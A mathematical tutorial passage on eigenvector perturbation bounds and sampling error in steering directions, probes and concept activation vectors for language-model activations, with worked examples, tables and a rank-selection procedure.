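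In statistical work, $\delta$ is awkward because it mixes eigenvalues from both matrices, and one of the two is usually unknown. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a bound that needs only the gap in the original matrix:

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k \sin^2\theta_i\Big)^{1/2} \le \frac{2\min\big(\sqrt{k}\,\|E\|,\; \|E\|_F\big)}{g}, \qquad g = \min\big(\lambda_{r-1} - \lambda_r,\; \lambda_s - \lambda_{s+1}\big),$$

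where $\lambda_0 = \infty$, $\lambda_{d+1} = -\infty$, and $\|E\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $E$. For a single eigenvector, this becomes $\sin\theta \le 2\|E\|/g$. The 2 appears because a perturbation moves the eigenvalues as well as the eigenvectors. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves by more than $\|E\|$.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows that the bound needs its factor of 2. In its two-dimensional form, a matrix has variances of 3 and 1 along its axes, and the perturbation changes them to $2 - \epsilon$ and 2. The leading eigenvector turns 90 degrees to the other axis. Here $\|E\| = 1 + \epsilon$ and $g = 2$, so the bound is $1 + \epsilon$, barely above the true sine of 1. Without the factor of 2, the formula would wrongly limit the turn to about 30 degrees.

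Yu and colleagues also show that $\hat V$ is close to $V$ entry by entry after a suitable rotation of its columns. The bound therefore covers the subspace but not the individual eigenvectors, unless the eigenvalues inside the group are well separated too. Because the theorem holds for any pair of symmetric matrices, a researcher can also treat the sample covariance as the original matrix and use its gap, which is known, leaving the size of $E$ as the only unknown.

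Wedin's theorem of 1972 covers rectangular matrices. Let $D$ be an $n \times d$ matrix with one prompt's activation, or one pair's activation difference, in each row, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values. The right singular vectors are directions in activation space, and the left singular vectors are patterns across prompts. If $D$ changes to $D + F$ with $\|F\| < \sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}$, then in the version that Chen and colleagues prove,

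$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|F\|}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1} - \|F\|}$$

holds for both the left and the right leading subspaces.

Wedin's theorem compares the matrices row by row, so it suits two checkpoints that process the same prompts. With two different samples of prompts, matching rows come from different prompts, so $F$ can be large even if both samples give the same directions. The Davis–Kahan theorem is the right one for that case because the covariance matrix does not depend on the order of the prompts.

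### The bounds on worked examples

The choice of version matters in the two-dimensional examples. With eigenvalues of 1.0 and 0.9 and $\|E\| = 0.05$, the Yu–Wang–Samworth bound is $2 \times 0.05/0.1 = 1$, which is vacuous because no sine exceeds 1. The perturbed eigenvalues are 1.021 and 0.879, so $\delta = 0.121$ and the original Davis–Kahan bound is 0.414, or 24.5 degrees, compared with a true turn of 22.5 degrees.

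With a third eigenvalue of 0.1, the plane spanned by the two leading eigenvectors can be more stable than either eigenvector. If the perturbation links only the first two axes, they mix with each other but their plane doesn't move. Setting every off-diagonal entry of the matrix to 0.05 also mixes in the third axis and gives $\|E\| = 0.1$. Each of the two leading eigenvectors then turns by between 23 and 24 degrees, but their plane turns by only 4.5 degrees. The plane turns less because the gap between the second and third eigenvalues is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, eight times the gap between the first and second.

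| Original eigenvalues | Chosen directions | True largest angle | Davis–Kahan bound | Yu–Wang–Samworth bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9 | First | 22.5° | 24.5° | Vacuous |
| 1.0, 0.5 | First | 5.7° | 5.7° | 11.5° |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | First | 24° | 57° | Vacuous |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | First two | 4.5° | 7.1° | 17.8° |

A researcher who has both matrices can compute the angles between their subspaces directly. The bounds are useful when one matrix is unavailable, as the population covariance always is, or when the researcher wants to explain why one subspace turned and another didn't.

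### What perturbs the matrix in practice

When a researcher estimates a covariance matrix from $n$ prompts, the perturbation is the sampling error. Its size depends on the effective rank, which *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators* (2014) defines as the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|\Sigma\|}.$$

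This equals $d$ if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For Gaussian data, the typical error is, up to a constant factor,

$$\|\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\| \approx \|\Sigma\|\,\max\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{eff}}}{n}},\; \frac{r_{\text{eff}}}{n}\right).$$

The number of coordinates matters only through $r_{\text{eff}}$, so a model with 4,096-dimensional activations may need far fewer than 4,096 prompts.

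Suppose $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, $r_{\text{eff}} = 50$ and the constant is 1. With 128 prompts, the error is about 0.63 and the Yu–Wang–Samworth bound is 2.5, which is vacuous. To guarantee a turn of at most 30 degrees, the error must fall to 0.125, which requires 3,200 prompts. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. Zou and colleagues typically used far fewer prompts, so such a guarantee would rarely apply to their directions, although the directions may still be good.

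The rate also assumes independent prompts. If someone writes 128 prompts by filling in 16 templates, the effective sample size may be much closer to 16 than to 128.

A model update also perturbs the matrix. Running the same prompts through two checkpoints gives two covariance matrices, and $E$ is the difference between them. This difference reflects a real change in the model, so it does not shrink as the number of prompts grows, and it need not be small.

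However, a large $E$ may not turn the subspace at all. If fine-tuning multiplied every activation by 1.2, it would multiply the covariance matrix by 1.44 and leave every eigenvector unchanged. With eigenvalues of 1.0 and 0.5, $\|E\|$ would be 0.44, and both bounds would be vacuous even though the subspace had not turned. Only the part of $E$ that links the chosen subspace to the rest of the space can turn it. Rescaling both matrices to the same total variance before comparing them removes the effect of uniform scaling.

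### When dimensions outnumber prompts

Random matrix theory gives an exact answer for one simple model. Suppose the population covariance is

$$\Sigma = I + \ell\, v v^\top ,$$

so that the variance is 1 in every direction except $v$, where it is $1 + \ell$. The extra variance $\ell$ is the spike. Let the dimension $d$ and the number of samples $n$ both grow, with the ratio $\gamma = d/n$ fixed. The cosine between the leading sample eigenvector $\hat v$ and the population direction $v$ then approaches a limit:

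$$\cos^2\theta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le \sqrt{\gamma}, \\[4pt] \dfrac{1 - \gamma/\ell^2}{1 + \gamma/\ell} & \text{if } \ell > \sqrt{\gamma}. \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, principal component analysis still returns a leading direction, but it is unrelated to $v$.

With $d = 4{,}096$ and 1,024 samples, $\gamma = 4$ and the threshold is 2. A spike of $\ell = 4$, which gives the true direction five times the variance of any other, is therefore recoverable. But $\cos^2\theta = (1 - 0.25)/(1 + 1) = 0.375$, so the cosine is 0.61 and the estimated direction is 52 degrees from the true one. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 5,700 samples. With only 128 samples, $\gamma$ is 32 and the threshold rises to 5.7, so this spike would be unrecoverable.

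The sample eigenvalues are misleading too. With $\gamma = 4$, pure noise of variance 1 produces sample eigenvalues as large as $(1 + \sqrt{\gamma})^2 = 9$, while the spike direction, whose true variance is 5, produces one of about 10. A true gap of 4 therefore appears as a gap of about 1. The error $\|E\|$ is also at least 8, so the Yu–Wang–Samworth bound with the true gap is at least 4, which is useless even though the estimated direction carries information about $v$.

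The formula assumes isotropy (equal variance in all directions other than $v$), but activations are far from isotropic. Given the low effective dimensionality that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found, using the full width for $\gamma$ can greatly overstate the noise. But uneven noise can also have a few large eigenvalues close to the spike or above it. For more general spectra, *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles* (2009) derives how each sample eigenvector spreads over the population eigenvectors. In its example, the leading sample eigenvector departs strongly from the leading population eigenvectors once there are fewer than about ten samples per variable. Studies of steering vectors often use fewer than one sample per ten variables.

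### Loose bounds and first-order estimates

The bounds cover the worst-case alignment of $E$ with the eigenvectors, so real perturbations can turn the subspace much less than the bounds allow. Li, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, compared the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss, with the second moment of the gradients during the training of small image and synthetic-data classifiers. On datasets with ten classes, the ten leading principal angles between the two matrices were close to zero throughout most of training.

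The eigenvalues agreed far less well. On harder problems, near the end of training, the leading eigenvalues of the gradient matrix were at least ten times smaller than those of the Hessian. The difference between the matrices was then about as large as the Hessian, so the Yu–Wang–Samworth bound was vacuous even though the leading subspaces agreed. This resembles the rescaled activations above, where $E$ is large but mostly changes the eigenvalues. These were small networks, not language models, but the explanation doesn't depend on the type of network.

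Random noise is another favourable case. *Unperturbed* (2017) points out that the bounds from Weyl's inequality and the Davis–Kahan theorem can be much too loose when the perturbation is random. For an $n \times n$ matrix, Weyl's inequality allows the top eigenvalues to move by an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$, but under random noise they move by only about $\sqrt{\log n}$. At $n = 4{,}096$, these are 64 and about 3, ignoring constants.

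*Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) notes that without knowledge of the perturbed eigenvalues, the classical bound needs a gap about ten times larger than the norm of the perturbation, $\|E\|$. It proves a bound that works with smaller gaps if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the original matrix. Fine-tuning may not meet this condition, since it may act on directions that the model already uses heavily.

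A more direct remedy is to estimate the turn instead of bounding it. Rayleigh–Schrödinger theory, which comes from physics and which *Eigenvector Under Random Perturbation* (2017) develops for random noise, gives the first-order approximation

$$\hat v_1 \approx v_1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} \frac{v_j^\top E\, v_1}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_j}\; v_j .$$

Each term divides its own share of the perturbation by its own gap, whereas the norm bound divides all of $\|E\|$ by the smallest gap. Loukas (2017) proved a matching result for a wide family of distributions in *How close are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the sample and actual covariance matrices?* The overlap between a sample eigenvector and a different population eigenvector shrinks as the distance between their eigenvalues grows, so errors lie mainly along directions with similar variance.

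For Gaussian data, the numerator $v_j^\top E v_1$ has mean zero and variance $\lambda_1\lambda_j/n$. The expected squared sine is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sin^2\theta \approx \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{j \ge 2}\frac{\lambda_j}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_j)^2}.$$

Suppose a covariance matrix with one eigenvalue of 10, one of 5 and a hundred of 1 is estimated from 128 prompts. Its effective rank is 11.5, so the sampling error is about 3 and the Yu–Wang–Samworth bound on the sine is $2 \times 3/5 = 1.2$. The first-order formula gives an expected squared sine of 0.11, a turn of about 20 degrees. The eigenvalue of 5 sets the gap but contributes only a seventh of that 0.11, and the hundred eigenvalues of 1 contribute the rest. The formula's $\lambda_1\lambda_j$ term assumes Gaussian activations. Real activations are not Gaussian, but a researcher can replace that term with the measured variance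 of the product of the two component scores.

The approximation fails when the perturbation is comparable to the gap. For the spike model, it estimates the squared sine as $\gamma(1+\ell)/\ell^2$, which is the exact value multiplied by $1 + \gamma/\ell$. With $\ell = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the estimated turn is 10.2 degrees and the exact turn is 10.1. With $\gamma = 4$, the estimated squared sine is 1.25, which is impossible. *Eigenvector Under Random Perturbation* shows that no better method could help in general, because raising $\lambda_2$ by slightly more than the gap swaps the first two eigenvectors.

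The same idea extends to subspaces. In a study of word vectors, Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, considered symmetric noise whose entries are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the $k$ leading directions, their limit on the expected error, as measured by the sines of the principal angles, is

$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \le k < j} (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^{-2}} .$$

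The sum includes every pair of eigenvalues on opposite sides of the cut, so gaps within the chosen group do not affect it. For eigenvalues of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 with $\sigma = 0.05$, a cut after the second eigenvalue gives 0.084, or 4.8 degrees. The perturbation with 0.05 in every off-diagonal entry turned the plane by 4.5 degrees. A cut after the first eigenvalue gives 0.50, or 30 degrees.

### Applications to language-model representations

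The most direct application to language models concerns changes between layers, not between samples or checkpoints. In *Spectral Principal Paths*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 pairs of inputs for each concept and stacked the differences in activations into one matrix per layer. They tracked the leading right singular vector across the layers of four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They did not subtract the mean difference first, so this vector partly reflects it.

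Their version of Wedin's theorem bounds how far the vector can turn from one layer to the next. The bound is $\sigma_1$ times the sum of three terms, divided by the gap $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$. The three terms measure how far the average layer update turns the vector, how much the updates vary between inputs, and how nonlinear they are. The theorem assumes that $\sigma_1$ is much larger than $\sigma_2$, but the measured ratios of $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ averaged only 1.59 to 1.83. At a ratio of 1.59, the gap is 37% of $\sigma_1$, so if $\sigma_1$ is similar in both layers, the three terms must add up to less than 0.37 for the bound to rule out any angle.

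The cosine between vectors in adjacent layers averaged between 0.79 and 0.88, depending on the model, which corresponds to a turn of roughly 28 to 38 degrees per layer. Tian and colleagues call this highly stable, but their estimate of the total drift over 32 layers assumes a turn of 5.7 degrees per layer. That gives 182 degrees if all the turns add up and 32 degrees if they point in independent directions, and Tian and colleagues take the smaller figure as consistent with stability. The turns they measured would add up to more than 150 degrees even if the directions were independent, so their data do not support the 32-degree estimate.

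In an experiment more useful for choosing prompts, they put the same long prefix in front of every input. This lowered the average singular-value ratio to between 1.29 and 1.36, and the average cosine to between 0.71 and 0.80. The prefix also changed the length and content of the inputs, as they acknowledge, so correlated contexts may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a reason to check the eigengap whenever all prompts share a long template.

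In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive exact ties between eigenvalues from a model of how often words in a taxonomy occur together. They assume that this frequency depends only on the distance between the words in the tree. For a tree of organisms, the second principal component separates plants from animals. The third and fourth have equal eigenvalues and span the plane in which birds differ from fish and flowers from trees. Any rotation of these two components within the plane is equally valid, so the question of whether two models share "the third component" has no clear answer.

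For this reason, they compared the span of the first $k$ components instead of individual ones, using the same overlap measure as above. They tested word vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. Across many 15-word trees, the overlap with the theoretical subspaces was well above the overlap for trees with shuffled labels.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the theorem in a proof about an SAE method. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) applies it to a sequence of matrices taken from a sliding window over neural network training steps. It stresses that the theorem depends only on the size of the gap, not on whether noise or a weaker signal lies below it. The paper also concludes that the dominant subspace rotates as the gap closes. The theorem alone does not imply this, because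 a large upper bound allows rotation but doesn't guarantee it.

### Choosing a rank at a gap

These results suggest choosing the number of directions $k$ where the spectrum has a gap, and not by a round number or a fixed share of the variance. Weyl's inequality gives $\delta \ge g - \|E\|$, so the $k$ leading directions satisfy

$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|E\|}{g - \|E\|}, \qquad g = \lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1},$$

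as long as $\|E\| < g$. This excludes some angles only if the gap is more than twice the perturbation. A gap ten times the perturbation limits the turn to 6.4 degrees. A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the layer, token position, centring and units, then compute the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues. Changing any of these changes the gaps.
2. Estimate the sampling error. Split the prompts at random into two halves, keeping prompts from the same template together, and compute a covariance matrix for each. Half the spectral norm of their difference approximates $\|E\|$ for the full sample. Average this over several splits.
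3. List the gap after each $k$ and mark those larger than $2\|E\|$. For eigenvalues of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 with an estimated error of 0.1, the gap of 0.1 after the first fails and the gap of 0.8 after the second passes, so $k = 2$.
4. If no gap passes, compute the first-order estimate for each cut. A cut with an estimated squared sine well below 1 may still be usable, although nothing guarantees it.
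5. Among the cuts that remain, take the smallest $k$ that keeps the concept, judged by detection or steering on separate prompts. Yin and Shen describe the trade-off for word vectors: too few dimensions discard signal, and too many let in noise.
6. Keep $k$ fixed when comparing samples or checkpoints, and report the subspace instead of its separate axes unless the gaps inside it are also large. Measure the final principal angles on prompts that played no part in choosing $k$.

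*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) explains that even with $k$ fixed, if the perturbation is too large or the gap too small, there may be no interval that contains exactly the first $k$ eigenvalues of both matrices. The theorem then compares subspaces of different dimensions. For two checkpoints, this can mean that a direction has entered or left the leading group. Listing both spectra will show this more clearly than an average overlap.

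Some spectra decline smoothly and have no usable gap at any $k$. The individual components are then largely arbitrary, and so is the cutoff between those kept and those dropped. If the concept has labels, a mean difference avoids the problem because it doesn't use eigenvalues.

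## Sampling error in mean differences and trained probes

The error of a mean difference depends on the length of the true difference relative to the noise in the two class averages, not on an eigengap. A trained probe uses much the same information but gives extra weight to dimensions where activations vary little, which can turn a small sampling error into a large angular error.

### The length of the difference against the noise

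Let $v$ be the difference between the two population means, and suppose that each class average uses $n$ independent examples. The estimate is $r = v + e$, where the error $e$ is zero on average. Averaging $n$ examples divides the variance by $n$, so the expected squared length of the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2 = \frac{T}{n}, \qquad T = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-).$$

Here $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and $T$ adds up the variances of all coordinates in both.

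If the noise spreads over many dimensions, $e$ is nearly perpendicular to $v$, as two random directions would be. The estimate is then the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides $\|v\|$ and $\sqrt{T/n}$. With $\tau = T/\|v\|^2$, its cosine with the population direction is

$$\cos(r, v) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \tau/n}} .$$

A second estimate $r' = v + e'$ from other examples has an error that is nearly perpendicular to both $v$ and $e$. The inner product of $r$ and $r'$ is therefore about $\|v\|^2$, while each has a squared length of about $\|v\|^2(1 + \tau/n)$, which gives

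$$\cos(r, r') \approx \frac{1}{1 + \tau/n} .$$

Two estimates agree less with each other than either does with the population direction, because both have sampling errors, and those errors are unrelated. With $\tau = 50$ and 100 examples per class, an estimate has a cosine of 0.82 with the population direction and 0.67 with another estimate. With 500 examples per class, these cosines rise to 0.95 and 0.91. A cosine of 0.95 with the population direction requires about $9\tau$ examples per class, and a cosine of 0.99 requires about $49\tau$. Halving the length of $v$ quadruples $\tau$ and therefore the number of examples needed.

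Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested the second formula in simulation, where it was off by at most 0.0015, and then on a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The second test used activations from six layers on 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Varshney repeatedly split the prompts in half and compared the directions computed from each half. Their average cosines were between 0.979 and 0.994, and the formula matched each average to within 0.0008. These values imply a $\tau$ between 0.8 and 2.8. At 2.8, a direction computed from 128 prompts per class, the number Arditi and colleagues used, would have a cosine of 0.99 with the population direction, and even ten prompts per class would give 0.88.

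This contrast was easy, though, because the harmful prompts came from a benchmark of harmful requests and the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. The two sets probably differ in topic and style too, and any such difference lengthens $v$. More data from the same sources would make the estimate of $v$ more precise but would not remove these differences from it. For a closer contrast, such as cyberattack requests against legitimate security questions, $v$ is probably shorter and $\tau$ larger.

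Uneven variances have little effect on the formulas, which depend only on the sum $T$. A high-variance direction close to $v$ could destabilize a principal component, but here it only adds its variance to $T$. If a few directions hold most of the noise, however, $e$ is no longer reliably perpendicular to $v$, and individual cosines can vary widely around the predicted value.

To estimate $\tau$ from data, a researcher should subtract $T/n$ from $\|r\|^2$ before dividing $T$ by it, because noise makes $\|r\|^2$ larger than $\|v\|^2$ by about that amount. With $\tau = 50$ and $n = 100$, skipping the subtraction gives an estimated $\tau$ of 33 and a predicted cosine with the population direction of 0.87, when the actual cosine is 0.82.

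If the classes have different sizes, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)/n_+ + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)/n_-$ replaces $T/n$. With 50 positive examples and equal traces, increasing the number of negative examples from 50 to infinity only halves the squared error.

Paired data can do much better. If $r$ is the average of $n$ differences within pairs, $T$ becomes the trace of the covariance of those differences:

$$T_{\text{pair}} = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(C),$$

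where $C$ is the covariance between the two members of a pair. Whatever the members share, such as the topic of the instruction, cancels. If they have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 in every coordinate, $T$ falls by 80%. A $\tau$ of 50 then becomes 10, and 100 pairs do the work of 500 unpaired examples per class.

### Overlapping data

Researchers often check a direction by comparing an estimate from part of the data with one from all of it. The smaller set's $n$ examples are then also among the larger set's $N$, so the two errors are no longer perpendicular. Their expected inner product is $(n/N)(T/n) = T/N$, and the cosine becomes

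$$\cos(r_n, r_N) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + \tau/N}{1 + \tau/n}} .$$

With $\tau = 50$ and a full set of 500 per class, the comparisons come out as follows.

| Examples per class | Cosine with the population direction | Cosine between two independent estimates | Cosine with the full set of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 250 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1 |

The last column always reaches 1, even if the full estimate is poor. When the classes have no true difference, the mean difference from $n$ of the $N$ samples still has a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/N}$ with the mean difference from all $N$, or 0.71 for half the data. The convergence curves in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) could have this bias because they compare subsets with a 500-pair reference vector.

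Disjoint halves avoid the problem but understate the accuracy of the full estimate, since each half has only $n/2$ examples per class. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to correlations between repeated tests of a model, corrects for this. If the split-half cosine is $c$, two independent samples of the full size would have a cosine of about $2c/(1+c)$, and the full estimate's cosine with the population direction would be about the square root of that. For example, a split-half cosine of 0.67 implies a cosine of 0.80 between two full-size samples and 0.89 between the full estimate and the population direction.

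Examples can also overlap by sharing a source. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimates directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. When the two halves of the data had no speakers in common, the two estimates of the anger direction had a cosine of only 0.65, compared with 0.60 between the directions for anger and surprise. When all directions used the same ten speakers, the shared voices accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions. The $n$ in the formulas is therefore closer to the number of speakers than to the number of recordings, just as prompts from one template don't count as independent.

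Noise can push the cosine between two different directions either way. Suppose the population directions have a true cosine of $c$, and the two mean differences have the same length and the same amount of noise. Independent data give an observed cosine of about

$$\frac{c}{1 + \tau/n}, \qquad \text{while fully shared errors give} \qquad \frac{c + \tau/n}{1 + \tau/n} .$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $\tau/n = 0.5$, the first is 0.33 and the second 0.67.

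The second case resembles running the same prompts through two versions of a model. Varshney did this for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, using 89 prompts per class. The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits. Because both models used the same prompts, the cosine between them should have been above 0.980 if the direction had not changed. The value of 0.965 is therefore good evidence that 4-bit storage rotated the direction, by about 15 degrees. Any rotation at 8 bits was too small to detect this way.

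### Low-variance dimensions in discriminant probes

Along an axis where the activations have variance $s_j$, the discriminant probe $w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} r$ divides the mean difference by $s_j + \lambda$. If both classes have covariance $\Sigma$, the sampling variances along that axis are

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_j) = \frac{2 s_j}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_j) = \frac{2 s_j}{n\,(s_j + \lambda)^2},$$

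treating $\Sigma$ as known. A mean difference is noisiest where the activations vary most. Without regularisation, the probe's variance is $2/(n s_j)$, so it is noisiest where they vary least. A positive $\lambda$ caps the variance along any axis at $1/(2n\lambda)$, which it reaches where $s_j = \lambda$.

A two-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Let $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and $v = (1, 0.02)$, and suppose the estimate of $v$'s second coordinate is 0.02 too high or too low, which is one standard deviation with 50 examples per class. The table gives each direction's angle from the first axis.

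| Direction | Error of −0.02 | No error | Error of +0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant probe, $\lambda = 0$ | 0° | 63° | 76° |
| Discriminant probe, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0° | 11° | 22° |
| Mean difference | 0° | 1.1° | 2.3° |

The 76-degree range does almost no harm to detection. If the classes are Gaussian, every direction in the table has an AUROC of about 0.76, and the scores from the two extreme probes have the correlation of 0.93 calculated earlier. The range is a bigger problem for steering, because adding $w$ to the activations shifts them very differently depending on which sample $w$ was estimated from.

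Regularisation biases the probe. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its angle settles around 11 degrees as the data grow, while the best detector lies at 63. This bias doesn't noticeably reduce performance here, but it would if the second coordinate carried a strong signal. With $v = (1, 0.2)$, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.77 for the mean difference. The unregularised probe is also stable in this case, with an angle between 86.8 and 87.4 degrees, because the signal in the second coordinate is ten times the error.

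Real activations can resemble this second case. Sadeghi and Becker varied $\lambda$ for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best when $\lambda$ was at least ten times larger, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. A penalty may therefore work well for a steering vector even if it makes a monitor much less accurate.

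The covariance matrix is also an estimate, which makes small values of $\lambda$ even riskier. Sadeghi and Becker show that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, letting $\lambda$ approach zero leaves only the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations. Every training example in a class then gets exactly the same score. The separation looks perfect, but the direction depends on which examples were sampled.

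### Logistic probes and separable data

With unlimited data from Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix, a logistic probe has the same direction as the discriminant probe and is equally sensitive to low-variance dimensions. With a few hundred examples, perfect separation usually causes problems before this sensitivity does. If a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimize the loss.

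To test how often the training data are linearly separable, *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear classifiers to activations from 28 layers on six datasets, and reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations. In these cases, a squared penalty on the weights restores a finite solution. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, that solution turns towards the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary. Removing a few of those examples can therefore change the probe's direction, though it would barely move a mean over hundreds of examples.

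Stopping the training early has a similar effect to a penalty. If the weights start at zero and the classes are balanced, the first step of gradient descent on the logistic loss points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps adjust for the covariance, and they do so last in the dimensions with the least variance. The algebra is simplest for a quadratic loss whose minimum is the discriminant probe. After $t$ small steps of size $\eta$, the weight along axis $j$ is

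$$w_j \approx \frac{r_j}{s_j}\left(1 - e^{-\eta t s_j}\right),$$

which stays close to $\eta t\, r_j$ as long as $s_j$ is well below $1/(\eta t)$. Stopping at $\eta t = 10$ therefore acts much like $\lambda = 0.1$. In the two-dimensional example, it limits the largest angle to 21 degrees instead of 76.

Two logistic probes can point in different directions simply because one trained for longer. Regularisation can also change without the user noticing, because many packages add the penalty to the total loss over all examples instead of the average. The same setting then regularises less as the dataset grows, so a comparison of probes across sample sizes mixes sampling error with the effect of changing regularisation.

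### Tests on concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is the direction of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept from random examples. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018, mainly for image classifiers. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) studies how the vector changes with the choice of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and let the number of random ones, $N$, grow.

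For a mean difference, the sum of the coordinate variances is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)/N$, where $\Sigma_-$ is the covariance of the random examples. For logistic regression with a squared penalty, Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the weights approach a fixed vector, with normally distributed errors whose variance also falls as $1/N$. The proof assumes, among other things, that the random examples surround the average concept example in every direction and that the weights converge. They derived the same rate for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use.

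Their experiments covered images, tables, text and combined image-text models, including one language model with 1.7 billion parameters. For each $N$ from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors from separate random draws, measured their variance, and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$. The table shows the fits for one layer of an image classifier, ResNet-50, and the variances they imply. Under a pure $1/N$ law, the variance would fall by a factor of 30 between the table's two sample sizes.

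| Method | Fitted variance | At $N = 10$ | At $N = 300$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $7.24/N + 0.011$ | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21 |
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.100$ | 0.87 | 0.126 | 7 |
| Hinge loss | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.79 | 0.498 | 1.6 |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variance falls roughly as $1/N$ for all these methods. Their fits support this well for the mean difference but poorly for the hinge loss, where a constant term accounts for nearly all the variance at $N = 300$. The ordering was the same for a text classifier, where the constant was near zero for the mean difference, 0.12 for logistic regression and 0.22 for the hinge loss. The theorems describe the limit of very large $N$, and a classifier trained with 300 random examples can evidently be far from that limit.

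On the tabular data, they also varied how they fitted the logistic probes. Stronger regularisation lowered the variance, as expected from the discriminant formula. Changing the random seed for the probes' initial weights made almost no difference, so the choice of examples caused most of the instability.

Adding random examples cannot remove the sampling error from the concept examples, which number about 50 per concept in a widely used image dataset. As $N$ grows, the vector converges to the best fit for those 50 examples, not to the population direction. In a separate test, Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding concept examples also made the vectors more stable.

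Some quantities remain noisy even when the vector is stable. One is the usual summary of a concept's influence on a class, which is the share of inputs for which moving along the vector raises the class score. In many settings, the variance of this share levelled off as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero, so that a tiny change in the vector's direction flips the sign. They recommend averaging the share over several runs, which lowers its variance in proportion to the number of runs. A monitor with many prompts near its threshold would have the same problem.

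### Stability and accuracy of ridge-tuned probes

Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off between stability and accuracy in language models. Their method, RAPTOR, is a logistic probe with a squared (ridge) penalty, whose strength they choose by accuracy on validation data. They compared it with a mean difference, a logistic probe with a fixed penalty, and the published methods GCS, which averages over several estimated directions, and xRFM, which is nonlinear.

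The stability test covered three models on six datasets, for a total of 18 settings and 768 layers. At each layer, every method was refitted 20 times, each time without a random 20% of the training and validation data, and the absolute cosine was averaged over all pairs of refits. Each refit included a new search for RAPTOR's penalty. The table gives the median across settings of each setting's layer-averaged cosine. It also gives test accuracy, averaged over layers, from a larger comparison covering six models.

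| Method | Cosine between refits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 74.7% |
| GCS | 0.95 | 78.5% |
| RAPTOR | 0.90 | 81.9% |
| Logistic probe, fixed penalty | 0.81 | 78.3% |
| xRFM | 0.70 | 81.9% |

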